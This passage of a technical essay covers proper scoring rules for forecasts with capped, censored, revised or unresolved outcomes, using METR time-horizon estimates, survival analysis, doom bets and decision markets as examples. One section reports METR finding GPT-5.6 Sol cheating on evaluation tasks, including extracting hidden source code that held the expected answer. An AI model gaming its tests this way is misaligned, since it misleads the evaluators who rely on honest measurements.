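METR's chart has a ceiling because estimating a model's ability requires tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few to put an upper bound on its ability. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, writes on Planned Obsolescence that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

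Even the floor of 16 hours is uncertain. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for the model's horizon. A question about the true horizon would therefore have no definite lower bound, but the method below applies to a question about METR's published estimate, which would have one.

### Capping the forecast and the outcome

Suppose the record is reliable up to a known ceiling c. The grader replaces both ends of the interval and the outcome by their minimum with c, then computes the Winkler score as usual:

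IS_c = Winkler score of [min(a, c), min(b, c)] for the outcome min(y, c).

The grader can always compute min(y, c), because the record shows y when y is below c, and min(y, c) equals c otherwise.

The capped score is also proper, for the same reason as the threshold score for flood losses, with min(x, c) in place of max(x, t). Capping never reverses the order of two values, so if q is the forecaster's honest quantile at some level, min(q, c) is the quantile of the capped outcome at that level. Capping the ends of her honest interval therefore gives the correct central interval for the capped outcome, and no other report has a better expected score.

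Like the threshold score, the capped score is not strictly proper, because every upper end at or above c gives the same result. But if the quantity can't be negative, the capped outcome lies between 0 and c, so the expected score is finite even for a distribution with an infinite mean, which is an advantage over the ordinary score.

Several simpler methods are improper. If the grader drops the censored cases, forecasters do best to describe only the outcomes below 16 hours, just as flood forecasters do best to exaggerate when only the worst years count. If the grader enters 16 as the outcome but does not cap the intervals, a 90% interval of 20 to 60 hours scores 120 (40 for its width and 20 × 4 for missing 16 by 4 hours), although it is consistent with the record. Capping the intervals only when the outcome reaches 16 also fails, because an upper end above 16 then adds width when the outcome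 is below 16 and gains nothing when it is above. Forecasters would therefore do best never to report an upper end over 16. The grader has to cap every forecast of the quantity, including those whose outcomes the record shows in full.

The ceiling must not depend on the outcome either. Suppose a database has recorded 40 incidents so far and the grader uses 40 as the ceiling. An interval of 1,000 to 2,000 is then capped to [40, 40] and gets a perfect score of 0, as it would for any count up to 1,000. The grader therefore still has to wait for late reports or estimate their number.

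Sometimes the grader can rank two forecasters without a cap. If the horizon is at least 16 hours, a 90% interval of 10 to 40 beats one of 4 to 12 by at least 58 points, whatever the exact horizon. But she can't rank 10 to 30 against 10 to 60. If she keeps only the comparisons she can settle, she is again selecting cases by their outcomes.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of tasks. Its horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

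The table shows the scores of three 90% intervals under each figure. "Over 270" is counted as 270, so the uncapped scores for that figure are minimums.

| Interval (hours) | 11.3 | 71 | 270 | Capped at 16: 11.3 | Capped at 16: 71 or 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 | 30 | 650 | 4,630 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 to 60 | 214 | 260 | 4,240 | 94 | 0 |
| 8 to 14 | 6 | 1,146 | 5,126 | 6 | 46 |

The cap removes the dispute over the interval of 10 to 40 hours. The capped interval is 10 to 16 hours, and all three outcomes fall inside it or at its upper end. Scoring on the log scale would have helped much less, since the uncapped interval would have scored 1.4, 12.9 or at least 39.6.

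The other two rows show that the interval of 10 to 40 was a lucky case. The forecaster who gave 20 to 60 comes last if METR's lowest figure is right and first if either of the others is. Capping only limits how much the dispute can change a score. The possible outcomes now run from 11.3 to 16 hours, a range of 4.7, so the score of a 90% interval can change by at most 20 × 4.7 = 94 points.

A better remedy is to state in the question how cheating will count. Counting cheating runs as failures lowers the estimated horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. Even with such a rule, the result depends on how much cheating the reviewers find. METR flags suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several people then check them. It also notes that prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

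### What the cap hides

The cap that makes the score robust also removes most of what forecasters disagree about. With a ceiling of 16 hours, Cotra's 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours for the end of 2026 becomes 15 to 16. Her original median of 24 hours and her later guess of over 100 both become 16, so her change of mind doesn't affect any capped score.

The capped outcome was also known long before the end of the year. The result for Claude Mythos Preview determined it in May, because the longest horizon on record can't fall unless METR revises its figures. Cotra's capped score was 1, and an interval of 15 to 400 hours would have scored the same.

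An organiser can avoid some of this loss by asking about something the tasks can still measure. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was only about three hours, so forecasts of it needed no cap. Longer tasks should also raise the ceiling. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. But a forecast made for the old tasks doesn't automatically apply to the new ones.

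### When the ceiling differs from case to case

The longest time that a medical study can observe differs between patients, because they join on different dates and some leave early. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, was developed for such records. The share of censored outcomes can be large. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention a 23-year study of prostate cancer in which 68% to 80% of the men did not die of the disease.

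Incident forecasts can take the same form. Suppose forecasters predict the number of months from an AI model's release to its first entry in an incident database, and nobody can use a model after its company retires it. If T is the time to the first incident and C is the time to retirement, the record contains only min(T, C) and which of the two came first.

The organiser could cap each forecast at the model's retirement date if she knew every date in advance, but she usually doesn't. If a model has an incident in month 8 and the company withdraws it in response, nobody will ever know when the company would otherwise have retired it.

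*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) solves this by averaging the capped score over the ceilings compatible with the record. Suppose a forecaster gave 2 to 20 months and the incident happened in month 8. Without a cap, her score would be the interval's width, 18. Now suppose models still in use at month 8 retire at ages spread evenly between 8 and 32 months. Half would retire before month 20, at 14 months on average, so the average capped upper end is (14 + 20)/2 = 17 and her score is 17 − 2 = 15. If the model had instead retired in month 14 without an incident, the ceiling would be known and her score would be 14 − 2 = 12.

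The grader must get the distribution of retirement ages from a source other than the forecasts. The averaged score stays proper as long as that distribution is correct and the same for everyone. Like the simple cap, the averaged score gives no information about times beyond the longest record any case could have.

### The censored logarithmic score

If forecasters give whole distributions, the grader can use the censored logarithmic score, for which she needs no information about ceilings. Let f be the forecaster's density and F her cumulative probability. The score is

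−log f(y) if the event happened at time y,

−log(1 − F(y)) if the record ended at time y without it.

In the censored case, 1 − F(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening after y. Suppose two forecasters use exponential distributions, one with a mean of 10 months and the other with a mean of 50. If a model is retired after 20 months without an incident, the first forecaster gave a probability of 13.5% to a wait longer than that and scores 2.0. The second gave it 67% and scores 0.4. If an incident happens in month 5 instead, the first forecaster has the lower, better score, 2.8 against 4.0.

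An interval alone doesn't contain enough information to compute this score. If the record ends inside a 90% interval, the grader knows only that the forecaster gave a probability between 5% and 95% that the event would happen after that point.

### Weighting the cases that remain

To score forecasts of the chance of an event by a fixed date, statisticians often use inverse-probability weighting. Each case whose result is known counts for itself and for similar cases whose records ended too early. If only half the cases were still on record at the relevant time, each case in that half counts twice.

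Suppose 40 of 100 models have an incident in month 6. Companies retire half of the other 60 in month 12, and the remaining 30 reach month 24 without an incident. If an organiser drops the 30 retired models when calculating the share with an incident within two years, she gets 40/70, or 57%. Under the Brier score, forecasters would then do best to report 57% too. With weighting, each of the 40 incidents counts once, because no models had been retired by month 6. Each of the 30 models that reached month 24 counts twice, because companies had retired half of the models without an incident. The share is then 40/(40 + 60), or 40%.

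Weighting gives the right answer only if retirement carries no information about future incidents, that is, if T and C are independent, or at least independent among cases with the same known features. A company might retire the models it considers most dangerous. If all 30 retired models would have had an incident before month 24, the right answer was 70%, although the record looks the same. Lillelund and colleagues note that observed data generally can't show whether censoring is independent. An organiser would have to find out why companies retired their models.

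The averaged cap and the censored logarithmic score depend on the same assumption. The simple cap does not depend on it if everyone knows the ceiling when the forecasts are made, because forecasters can then take into account anything they learn from the ceiling.

### Which survival scores are proper

Statisticians used several survival scores for years before anyone proved which were proper. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023), Yanagisawa credits Rindt and colleagues with the first rigorous proof, in 2022, that the censored logarithmic score is proper. That result seems secure, but accounts of the weighted Brier score conflict. Yanagisawa cites Rindt and colleagues as showing that neither the score at a single date nor its average over many dates is proper. Lillelund and colleagues cite the same paper as showing that the average is proper if censoring is random.

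Much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions. Jonkers and colleagues derive the weighted Brier score for a single date as a special case of their method, so it is proper if the weights are correct and some records last beyond that date. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) show in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that the weighted Brier score, its average and the censored logarithmic score are all strictly proper if every case eventually has the event, but can become improper if the study ends before every case has had it or if some cases never do. The Brier score's error favours forecasters who underestimate survival, and it grows with later dates and heavier censoring.

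This matters for rare events, since most AI models may never have a recorded incident. A forecaster who overstated the risk could then get a better Brier score than an honest one. In simulations by Zobolas and colleagues, the Brier score averaged over dates was more robust than the score at a single late date, and the logarithmic score behaved as a strictly proper score should. They recommend using at least 50 to 100 test cases and leaving the latest dates out of the average, for example those beyond the 80th percentile of follow-up. They still trust most earlier comparisons that used the averaged score.

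For quantile forecasts, and therefore for intervals, an older method by Portnoy splits each censored case into two weighted parts. It treats one part as having its event when the record ends and the other as having it at some very late time. Suppose the forecast is for the 95% quantile and the true probability of an event before the record ended is 80%. The early part then gets a weight of (0.95 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.75. Yanagisawa proves that the resulting score is proper if the weight is correct, but the correct weight depends on the true probability, which the forecasters are competing to estimate. If the grader takes that probability from each forecaster's own distribution, the weight changes with the forecast. Jonkers and colleagues found that scores with such weights sometimes reversed the correct ranking, while scores with fixed weights ranked the true distribution first.

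Many evaluations avoid these problems only by measuring something else. The most common measure in survival research is the C-index, which measures whether the cases a model ranked as riskier had the event sooner. Lillelund and colleagues point out that doubling every predicted time leaves the C-index unchanged. Of the 92 papers they reviewed, about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aim.

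### When the recorded value changes

If an outcome is subject to revision, a forecast of it can be scored at any time, but the score depends on when the grader reads the record. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon would fall from 320 minutes to 256. The slow-trend forecast's interval of 110 to 210 minutes would then score 100 + 20 × 46 = 1,020 instead of 2,300. The fast-trend interval of 250 to 900 would still score 650, so the ranking would not change. A cut of about 24% would reverse it.

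Revising the outcome by one unit can change the Winkler score of a 90% interval by at most 20 points. Here the 64-minute downward revision lowered the slow-trend interval's score by the full 1,280 points, because the outcome stayed above the interval.

The correction was small compared with these measurements' ordinary uncertainty, which already left some doubt about which forecaster should have won. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its error bars had historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, and wider for recent models such as Opus 4.5.

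Revisions can also make a good forecast look much worse. The AI Digest survey's median forecast of 60% for OSWorld was 6.3 points below the first recorded result and 12.6 points below the revised one. A 90% interval of 45% to 70% would have scored 25 at first and 77 after the revision.

A question should state both the date on which the grader will read the record and whether later corrections to it count. Forecasters may lose points because of someone else's mistake if corrections are ignored, but if they count, the grader may have to change scores years later.

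### When the yardstick changes

A new version of a test causes a larger problem than a correction, because the old and new results may be on different scales. METR measured the time horizons of seven models on both its original tasks and the larger set of January 2026. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) fitted a line to the logarithms of the two sets of horizons and found a slope of 1.206. Under this fit, if one model's horizon was twice another's on the old tasks, it was 2^1.206, or about 2.3, times the other's on the new ones, and a ratio of 8 became about 12.

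An organiser who multiplied every old forecast by the same number would therefore convert some of them badly. But seven models are too few to determine the right conversion. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.021 to 1.390, so a ratio of 8 on the old tasks could correspond to a ratio of about 8.4 to 18 on the new ones. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 models.

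The choice of scale also matters. Costa compared the scores of six models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages but 0.98 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. MMLU-Pro looks like MMLU with a constant shift in difficulty only on the log-odds scale, where the slope is close to 1.

Evaluators also use different tasks for different purposes. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks, including a restricted version of an AI research contest and a set of conceptual arguments. Such results can't resolve a question about time horizons, even though the same organisation produced them.

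### An audit of the record

Costa's paper, a preprint by a single author, audits the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress up to 12 August 2026. It covers 62 selected AI systems, of which 27 are closed and 35 have weights that anyone can download. Some forecasters predict a system's capability from the computing power used to train it, but only seven of the 62 systems have both a figure for that computing power and a measure of capability, such as METR's 50% horizon.

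Which values are missing depends partly on whether a system is open or closed. All 35 open systems have an estimate of computing power, but none has a METR horizon. Of the closed systems, 19 have no estimate of computing power, including every one released in 2026 that Costa selected. Testing such forecasts on the seven complete cases would therefore show little about how well the forecasts work for the latest models, because none of the seven is a closed system from 2026.

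The available outcomes also depend heavily on one organisation. Of 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 come from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa sums the squared shares of all sources and gets 0.542, the same concentration as about 1.85 sources of equal size. The sample was not random, so the exact figures describe Costa's selection and not the whole field. But an error in METR's method can affect many outcomes at once, as the March correction did. For a forecaster with 52 intervals for METR horizons, a single change to the fitting procedure could raise or lower the scores on many of them.

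## When no outcome is observed

The AI Digest survey asked participants whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models' persuasiveness from medium to high during 2025, and the median forecast was 40%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of rated risks in April 2025, so the question could not be resolved. On the three questions about OpenAI's ratings that were resolved, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.258. Including the fourth would have changed the average to 0.283 if the rating had risen and 0.233 if it had not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the missing outcome would have determined whether the median forecasts did better than that.

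An outcome can be missing for five reasons:

- The question is not yet due. A forecast about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at almost all mental work) will exist by 2050 may have to wait until 2050 for a score.
- The condition was never met. A manager asks how long developer A would take to finish a project if she hired him, and then she hires developer B.
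- The organiser annulled the question, as happened with persuasion.
- The quantity is counterfactual, which means that it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If a government orders people to wear masks, nobody can observe how many would have died without the order.
- Nobody is left to score the forecast, for example after a pandemic that kills everyone.

Annulment is fairly common. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical rate at about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting website. They used AI models to write 1,499 questions and had an expert check 100 of them. The expert would have annulled three, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the named sources had never published the figures. The automated system that recorded the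 outcomes annulled only one of the three and gave the others an answer, so a grader would not have known to exclude them.

### Scoring only the resolved questions

Most organisers simply leave unresolved questions out of the average. This changes which forecast gets the best expected score. Let R be 1 if the question resolves and 0 if it does not, and let S(r, Y) be a proper score for the report r and the outcome Y. The question then adds R × S(r, Y) to the forecaster's total, and she expects

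E[R × S(r, Y)] = P(R = 1) × E[S(r, Y) | R = 1].

If her report has no effect on whether the question resolves, P(R = 1) is fixed, so her best report minimises the second factor. Since S is proper, this is the report she would honestly give if she knew the question would resolve. Under the Winkler score, it is the central interval of her distribution for the outcome, conditional on the question resolving.

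Let f(y) be the density she believes. The density given resolution is

f(y | R = 1) = f(y) × P(R = 1 | Y = y) / P(R = 1).

The two densities are equal if resolution is independent of the outcome, meaning every outcome has the same chance of resolving. Otherwise some quantiles differ, and so do the intervals at some levels, though a particular interval may still be the same by chance.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a country's inflation rate next year is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 20%. Her honest central 90% interval is 1% to 19%. The statistics office always publishes rates up to 10%, but the government lets it publish only one in ten of those above 10%. Given that the rate is published, her central 90% interval is 0.55% to 14.5%.

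| Interval | Expected score, published years only | Expected score, all years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.55 to 14.5 | 17.0 | 29.2 |

The second interval contains 90% of the published rates but only 70% of all rates. A grader who sees only the published rates would call its author calibrated and prefer her forecasts.

Researchers in other fields have known about this problem for decades. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it in medicine to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on "verification bias", which arises when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients. Machine-learning researchers call it the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on selectively labelled records estimates the chance of an event among the people an expert selected,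 not among everyone.

Whether a forecast is resolved must be independent of the outcome, given what the forecaster knows. Suppose the statistics office publishes less often in election years, when inflation also tends to be higher. A forecaster who knows the election date has already allowed for this, and she still does best by reporting honestly if, within election years, every inflation rate has the same chance of being published. The problem arises when something she can't see affects both publication and inflation. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) similarly distinguishes the known features behind a past decision, which analysts can correct for, from hidden ones that also affect the outcome, which they can't.

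If the organiser knows the chance of resolution for every possible outcome, inverse-probability weighting makes honest forecasting the best strategy again. In the inflation example, each published rate above 10% would count ten times. But weighting cannot help with an outcome that has no chance of resolving.

Researchers sometimes use a different standard to score predictions whose outcomes can never be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for the clear cases and, for the others, experts' guesses about what would have happened.

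### Questions that are not yet due

A proper score stays proper when the outcome is delayed, as long as the forecaster will still care about the score when it comes. Grading before every question has resolved causes a problem, because some outcomes arrive sooner than others. For example, a question about whether AGI will arrive by 2050 can resolve as "yes" in any year, but as "no" only at the deadline. Until then, a forecaster scored only on resolved questions does best by answering 100%.

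Intervals for dates have the same weakness. Suppose a forecaster predicts when each of 100 inventions will appear and believes each wait follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years. Her honest 90% interval is 1 to 60 years. After five years, about 22 of the inventions will have appeared. If the grader scores only those, an interval of 0.2 to 4.7 years gives her the best expected score. The inventions that have not appeared are right-censored, so the grader can avoid the problem by capping every forecast and outcome at five years.

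Long waits are a bigger problem when forecasters stake money. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post on prediction markets, considers the question of whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Even doubling one's money by then would be a poor investment, returning less than 1% a year. The post suggests a chain of five-year markets, in which each pays according to the price of the next and only the last pays according to the outcome. This rewards forecasters for predicting what later forecasters will predict. It would also fail for questions about extinction, because each market pays only if people are still there to run the next one.

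### When the worst outcome ends the scoring

An organiser asks how many people engineered pandemics will kill over the next 13 years. One forecaster sees a 6% chance that they will kill everyone, or about 8 billion people. Otherwise she expects between 0 and 1 million deaths, with a good chance of none. Because she puts more than 5% probability on 8 billion deaths, her 95% quantile is 8 billion and her honest 90% interval is [0, 8 billion]. A rival who ignores the risk of extinction gives [0, 1 million].

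| | [0, 8 billion] | [0, 1 million] |
|---|---|---|
| Score if at most 1 million die | 8 billion | 1 million |
| Score if everyone dies | 8 billion | 160 billion |
| Expected score, given a 6% risk | 8 billion | 9.6 billion |

The first forecaster would expect to do better by reporting what she believes if someone could record a score in every case, but nobody can if everyone dies. If people survive, her penalty is 8 billion points and her rival's is 1 million, so on her own beliefs he wins whenever anyone is there to compare their scores. He would lose only after a disaster that killed more than about 400 million people and left the organiser able to work.

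The selection result explains why. No forecast is scored if extinction occurs, so she expects to score best by reporting her interval given survival, which is the same as the rival's. Survival is also very weak evidence that he was right. She gave it a probability of 94% and he gave it about 100%, so it favours him by a factor of only 1.06.

Scoring on the log scale, after adding 1 to every number, reduces his lead to about 9 points but does not reverse it. Asking for the probability of extinction doesn't help either. If anyone survives to grade the forecasts, a forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.0036 and one who said 0% gets a perfect score of 0. A conscientious forecaster might accept so small a loss, but she can't improve her score by doing so.

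If the risk had been 4% instead of 6%, the honest 90% interval would not have reached 8 billion, because the 5% probability above its upper end would have covered the whole risk. The interval score therefore does not reflect extinction risks below 5%, and it penalises forecasters who report larger ones.

### Default scores

The organiser could announce a default score d for every unresolved question. If d doesn't depend on the forecaster's report, it adds a constant P(R = 0) × d to her expected total, so her best report is still her interval conditional on resolution.

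A default outcome works better than a default score. If the organiser had announced that removing the persuasion category would count as "no", participants would have had a reason to give their honest probability that OpenAI would keep the category and raise the rating, although this is a slightly different question from the original. For a deadly pandemic, the obvious default is to count extinction as 8 billion deaths, but no forecaster would be alive to receive the score.

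### Payment in advance

People can bet on the end of the world if the one who doubts it will happen pays first. The economist Bryan Caplan describes such a bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In 2017 he paid $100 to Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface.

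Unlike a score paid afterwards, this arrangement can benefit the pessimist even if he is right, since he has the money in the meantime. His willingness to accept depends on his estimate of the risk. Suppose he puts the chance of doom at p and could otherwise borrow at an interest rate of r above inflation. He gains from the bet if

100 > (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)¹³.

In 2026, Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid him $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date (Caplan, 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The table shows how high the pessimist's estimate of p must be for each bet to pay, assuming the second lasts four years.

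| Bet | Borrowing at 2% above inflation | Borrowing at 5% above inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, over 13 years | 35% | 6% |
| 2026, over about 4 years | 46% | 39% |

We therefore can't infer much about what Yudkowsky believed from the first bet unless we know his borrowing costs. Caplan himself describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The second bet is more informative because interest has less time to accumulate. Caplan argues that people who take the danger seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. But even someone who thinks doom is 40% likely would expect a 60% chance of having to repay the debt.

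*doom loans* points out that paying a pessimist $100 now for $200 in ten years is the same as lending them the money at 7.18% a year. The pessimist may also default, since they probably plan to spend the money.

An organiser can turn any proper score into an advance payment. Each forecaster first pays the penalty she would owe if everyone died. If people survive, the organiser refunds the difference between that penalty and her actual score. Her expected cost then equals her expected score over all outcomes, including extinction. At one dollar per billion points, a forecaster who gives [0, 8 billion] pays $8 and gets nothing back. One who gives [0, 1 million] pays $160 and gets nearly all of it back if she survives. With a 6% risk of extinction, the narrower interval costs $9.60 on average, compared with $8 for the honest one.

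This works only if the refund includes exactly the right interest. If it includes none and forecasters could earn 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, locking up $160 for 13 years costs them about $36, so even someone who sees no danger would rather pay $8 for the alarming interval. If the organiser pays a tenth of a percentage point a year too much, the forecaster who sees a 6% risk does better to deny it. The method also assumes that money is worth as much to her if the world is about to end as it is otherwise.

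### Scoring smaller disasters

Another approach is to score forecasts of smaller or earlier events and trust the forecasters who do well on them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend groups of early-warning indicators that each resolve quickly. Their example is a scenario in which AI disrupts office work by about 2040. In 2015, experts chose three early signs that they expected to correlate strongly with this outcome and weakly with one another. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the questions that resolve soonest are often of doubtful relevance to the long-term risk.

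Testing a forecast on smaller disasters of the same kind relies on how the forecaster extrapolates to larger ones. Suppose two forecasters agree on how often a pandemic kills at least 1 million people. One puts the chance that such a pandemic kills more than x million at 1/√x, and the other puts it at 1/x. For more than 10 million deaths, their chances are 32% and 10%. By the earlier formula for checking coverage, about 17 pandemics that kill at least 1 million would be enough to tell the forecasters apart. For 8 billion deaths, their chances are 1.1% and 0.0125%, which differ by a factor of 89.

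A record of smaller pandemics can therefore be valuable if the same pattern holds for the largest ones, but the record can't show that it does. People may respond to a small pandemic in ways that prevent a larger one. Someone might also design a pathogen to kill everyone, in which case natural outbreaks would be a poor guide. Some routes to extinction may have no smaller versions.

### Forecasts conditional on a policy

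Many forecasts are meant to help someone choose between policies, so it is natural to ask for them in pairs, such as how many people will die if the government requires masks and how many will die if it does not. Only the forecast for the policy the government chooses can be scored.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reciprocal Scoring* that the difference between a forecast conditional on a policy and one conditional on its absence does not measure the policy's effect. For example, governments are more likely to mandate masks when a pandemic is severe. Suppose severe and mild pandemics are equally likely, and the government mandates masks in 90% of severe ones and 10% of mild ones. A severe pandemic kills 500,000 people without masks and 400,000 with them, while a mild one kills 100,000 without masks and 80,000 with them. The expected number of deaths is 368,000 if the government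 mandates masks and 140,000 if it does not. Someone who compared these two forecasts would conclude that masks increase deaths, although they reduce deaths by a fifth in both kinds of pandemic.

Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the government introduced the mask policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. A forecaster can then ignore the politics and think only about the effect of masks. But if the government does not act at once, nobody can check her answer against an outcome, and even if it does, nobody can observe the difference masks made. Karger and colleagues therefore score such answers against those of other forecasters.

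If the forecasts influence the choice, forecasters can also steer it towards the option that earns them the best score. Chen, Kash and colleagues give an example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, and the manager rewards experts for improving them. One expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she says so, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved B's forecast. If she pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, and she earns a reward for improving A's forecast.

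Interval scores give a forecaster a reason to steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecaster who predicts a terrible traffic jam on one road so that drivers take another, more predictable one. Suppose journey times are normally distributed, with a mean of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 12 on Route A, and a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3 on Route B. The city sends drivers along the route whose forecast interval has the lower midpoint.

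If the forecaster reports her intervals honestly, the city picks Route A and her expected Winkler score is 49.5. If she adds 20 minutes to both ends of her interval for Route A, the city picks Route B and her expected score is 12.4. Drivers lose ten minutes on average, and the record contains only a good forecast for Route B.

### Choosing at random

Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed "decision markets", in which people trade on the results of each possible action and the organiser cancels the trades on actions not taken. Chen and colleagues show how to remove the incentive to steer. The decision maker chooses at random, giving each action a a known probability pₐ above zero, and divides the score for the chosen action by that probability. The forecaster's expected total is

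Σ pₐ × (1/pₐ) × E[S(rₐ, Y) | a] = Σ E[S(rₐ, Y) | a],

where rₐ is her forecast for action a and the sum runs over all actions. The probabilities cancel. She expects the same total as if the decision maker could take every action and score every forecast, so she does best to be honest about each one.

The probabilities can still depend on the forecasts. For example, the city might give the route that looks faster a 98% chance of being chosen and the other a 2% chance. An honest forecaster then expects a total penalty of 49.5 + 12.4 = 61.9 points, whichever route looks faster. If she exaggerates the times on Route A by 20 minutes, her expected total rises to about 150, because her large penalty is multiplied by 50 on the few days when the city still picks Route A. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, add that forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, as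 long as they trust that none is zero.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a score can make each expert's own belief the unique best report only if every action has some chance of being taken. If two experts disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take, any given report has the same expected score for both of them, so the same report is best for both even though their beliefs differ.

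The multiplier can make penalties very large. At p = 0.02, each score is multiplied by 50, so the penalty for missing a travel time by 10 minutes rises from 200 points to 10,000. The possible payments grow as the chance of the unlikely action shrinks, and Chen and colleagues show that they have no upper limit if that chance can come arbitrarily close to zero. Forecasters who dislike risk may no longer want to report honestly. The record also grows slowly, since the city tries the less promising route only once in 50 decisions.

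Wang and Pfeiffer describe a version in which forecasters buy securities, so the purchase price covers the most they can lose. If the decision maker takes an action that had a 2% chance of being chosen, a security on that action and the outcome that occurs pays $50 instead of $1. Securities on all other actions become worthless, and their buyers get no refund. A trader's expected gain is the same as under the scoring version, but her actual gains and losses differ.

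The decision maker must also be willing to take the worse action. A city can send drivers down a slower road one day in 50. A company that asks how many deaths an AI system would cause if it ran a power grid can't reasonably leave the decision to chance when the forecasts look bad.

Boeken and colleagues discuss two alternatives that do not require a random choice. The city could pay the forecaster according to how quickly drivers arrive, which gives her the same goal as the city. It could then add a small bonus for accuracy on the chosen route. If the city knows that the routes' average times differ by at least five minutes, it can keep the bonus below what she earns for saving drivers five minutes, so that she never gains by recommending the slower route. Honesty about the chosen route is then her best strategy, but she still has no strict incentive to describe the rejected route correctly.

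The city could instead subtract from each score an estimate of the best expected score achievable on that route. An honest forecaster then expects zero on both routes and gains nothing by steering drivers to the predictable one. The estimators in the paper need at least two outcomes for each route, all observed under the same forecast. That is easy to arrange for traffic but not for a one-off decision.

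### Warnings that avert the event

A forecast can also change its own outcome. Suppose a health agency publishes a 90% interval for next month's hospital admissions, and the government orders social distancing whenever the upper end is above 1,000. The right interval is 800 to 1,500 without distancing and 200 to 500 with it. If the agency publishes 800 to 1,500, the government orders distancing and the forecast becomes wrong. If it publishes 200 to 500, the government does nothing and that forecast is wrong too, so the agency cannot publish a correct interval in this case.

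Suppose that 350 people would need a bed with distancing and 1,100 without it.

| Published interval | Government's response | Admissions | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1,500 | distancing | 350 | 9,700 |
| 200 to 500 | none | 1,100 | 12,300 |
| 200 to 1,001 | distancing | 350 | 801 |

The third interval scores best because it is just alarming enough to trigger distancing and still contains the outcome that follows. But it is not the right forecast of what would happen either with distancing or without it.

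Sometimes a correct forecast exists, but a different one has a better expected score. Suppose people become more careful as the stated probability of an outbreak rises, so that a forecast of F leads to a true probability of 0.6 − 0.6F. A forecast of 37.5% is then correct, because it leads to a probability of 37.5%. But the best expected Brier score comes from a forecast of about 41%, which lowers the true probability to about 35%. Rarer outbreaks are easier to predict, and this improves the score by more than the small error in the forecast worsens it.

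Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting separately for each possible response. The agency would forecast 800 to 1,500 admissions without distancing and 200 to 500 with it, and both intervals can be correct whatever the government decides. This works if the forecasts affect admissions only through the government's decision, and not, for example, by frightening people into staying at home. But the agency again gets a score for only one interval, so it may have a reason to influence the decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of how forecasts affect the decision, ordinary proper scores cannot guarantee honesty even about the option the government chooses. They also mention that some COVID-19 forecasters avoided the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, before any new measures could have much effect.

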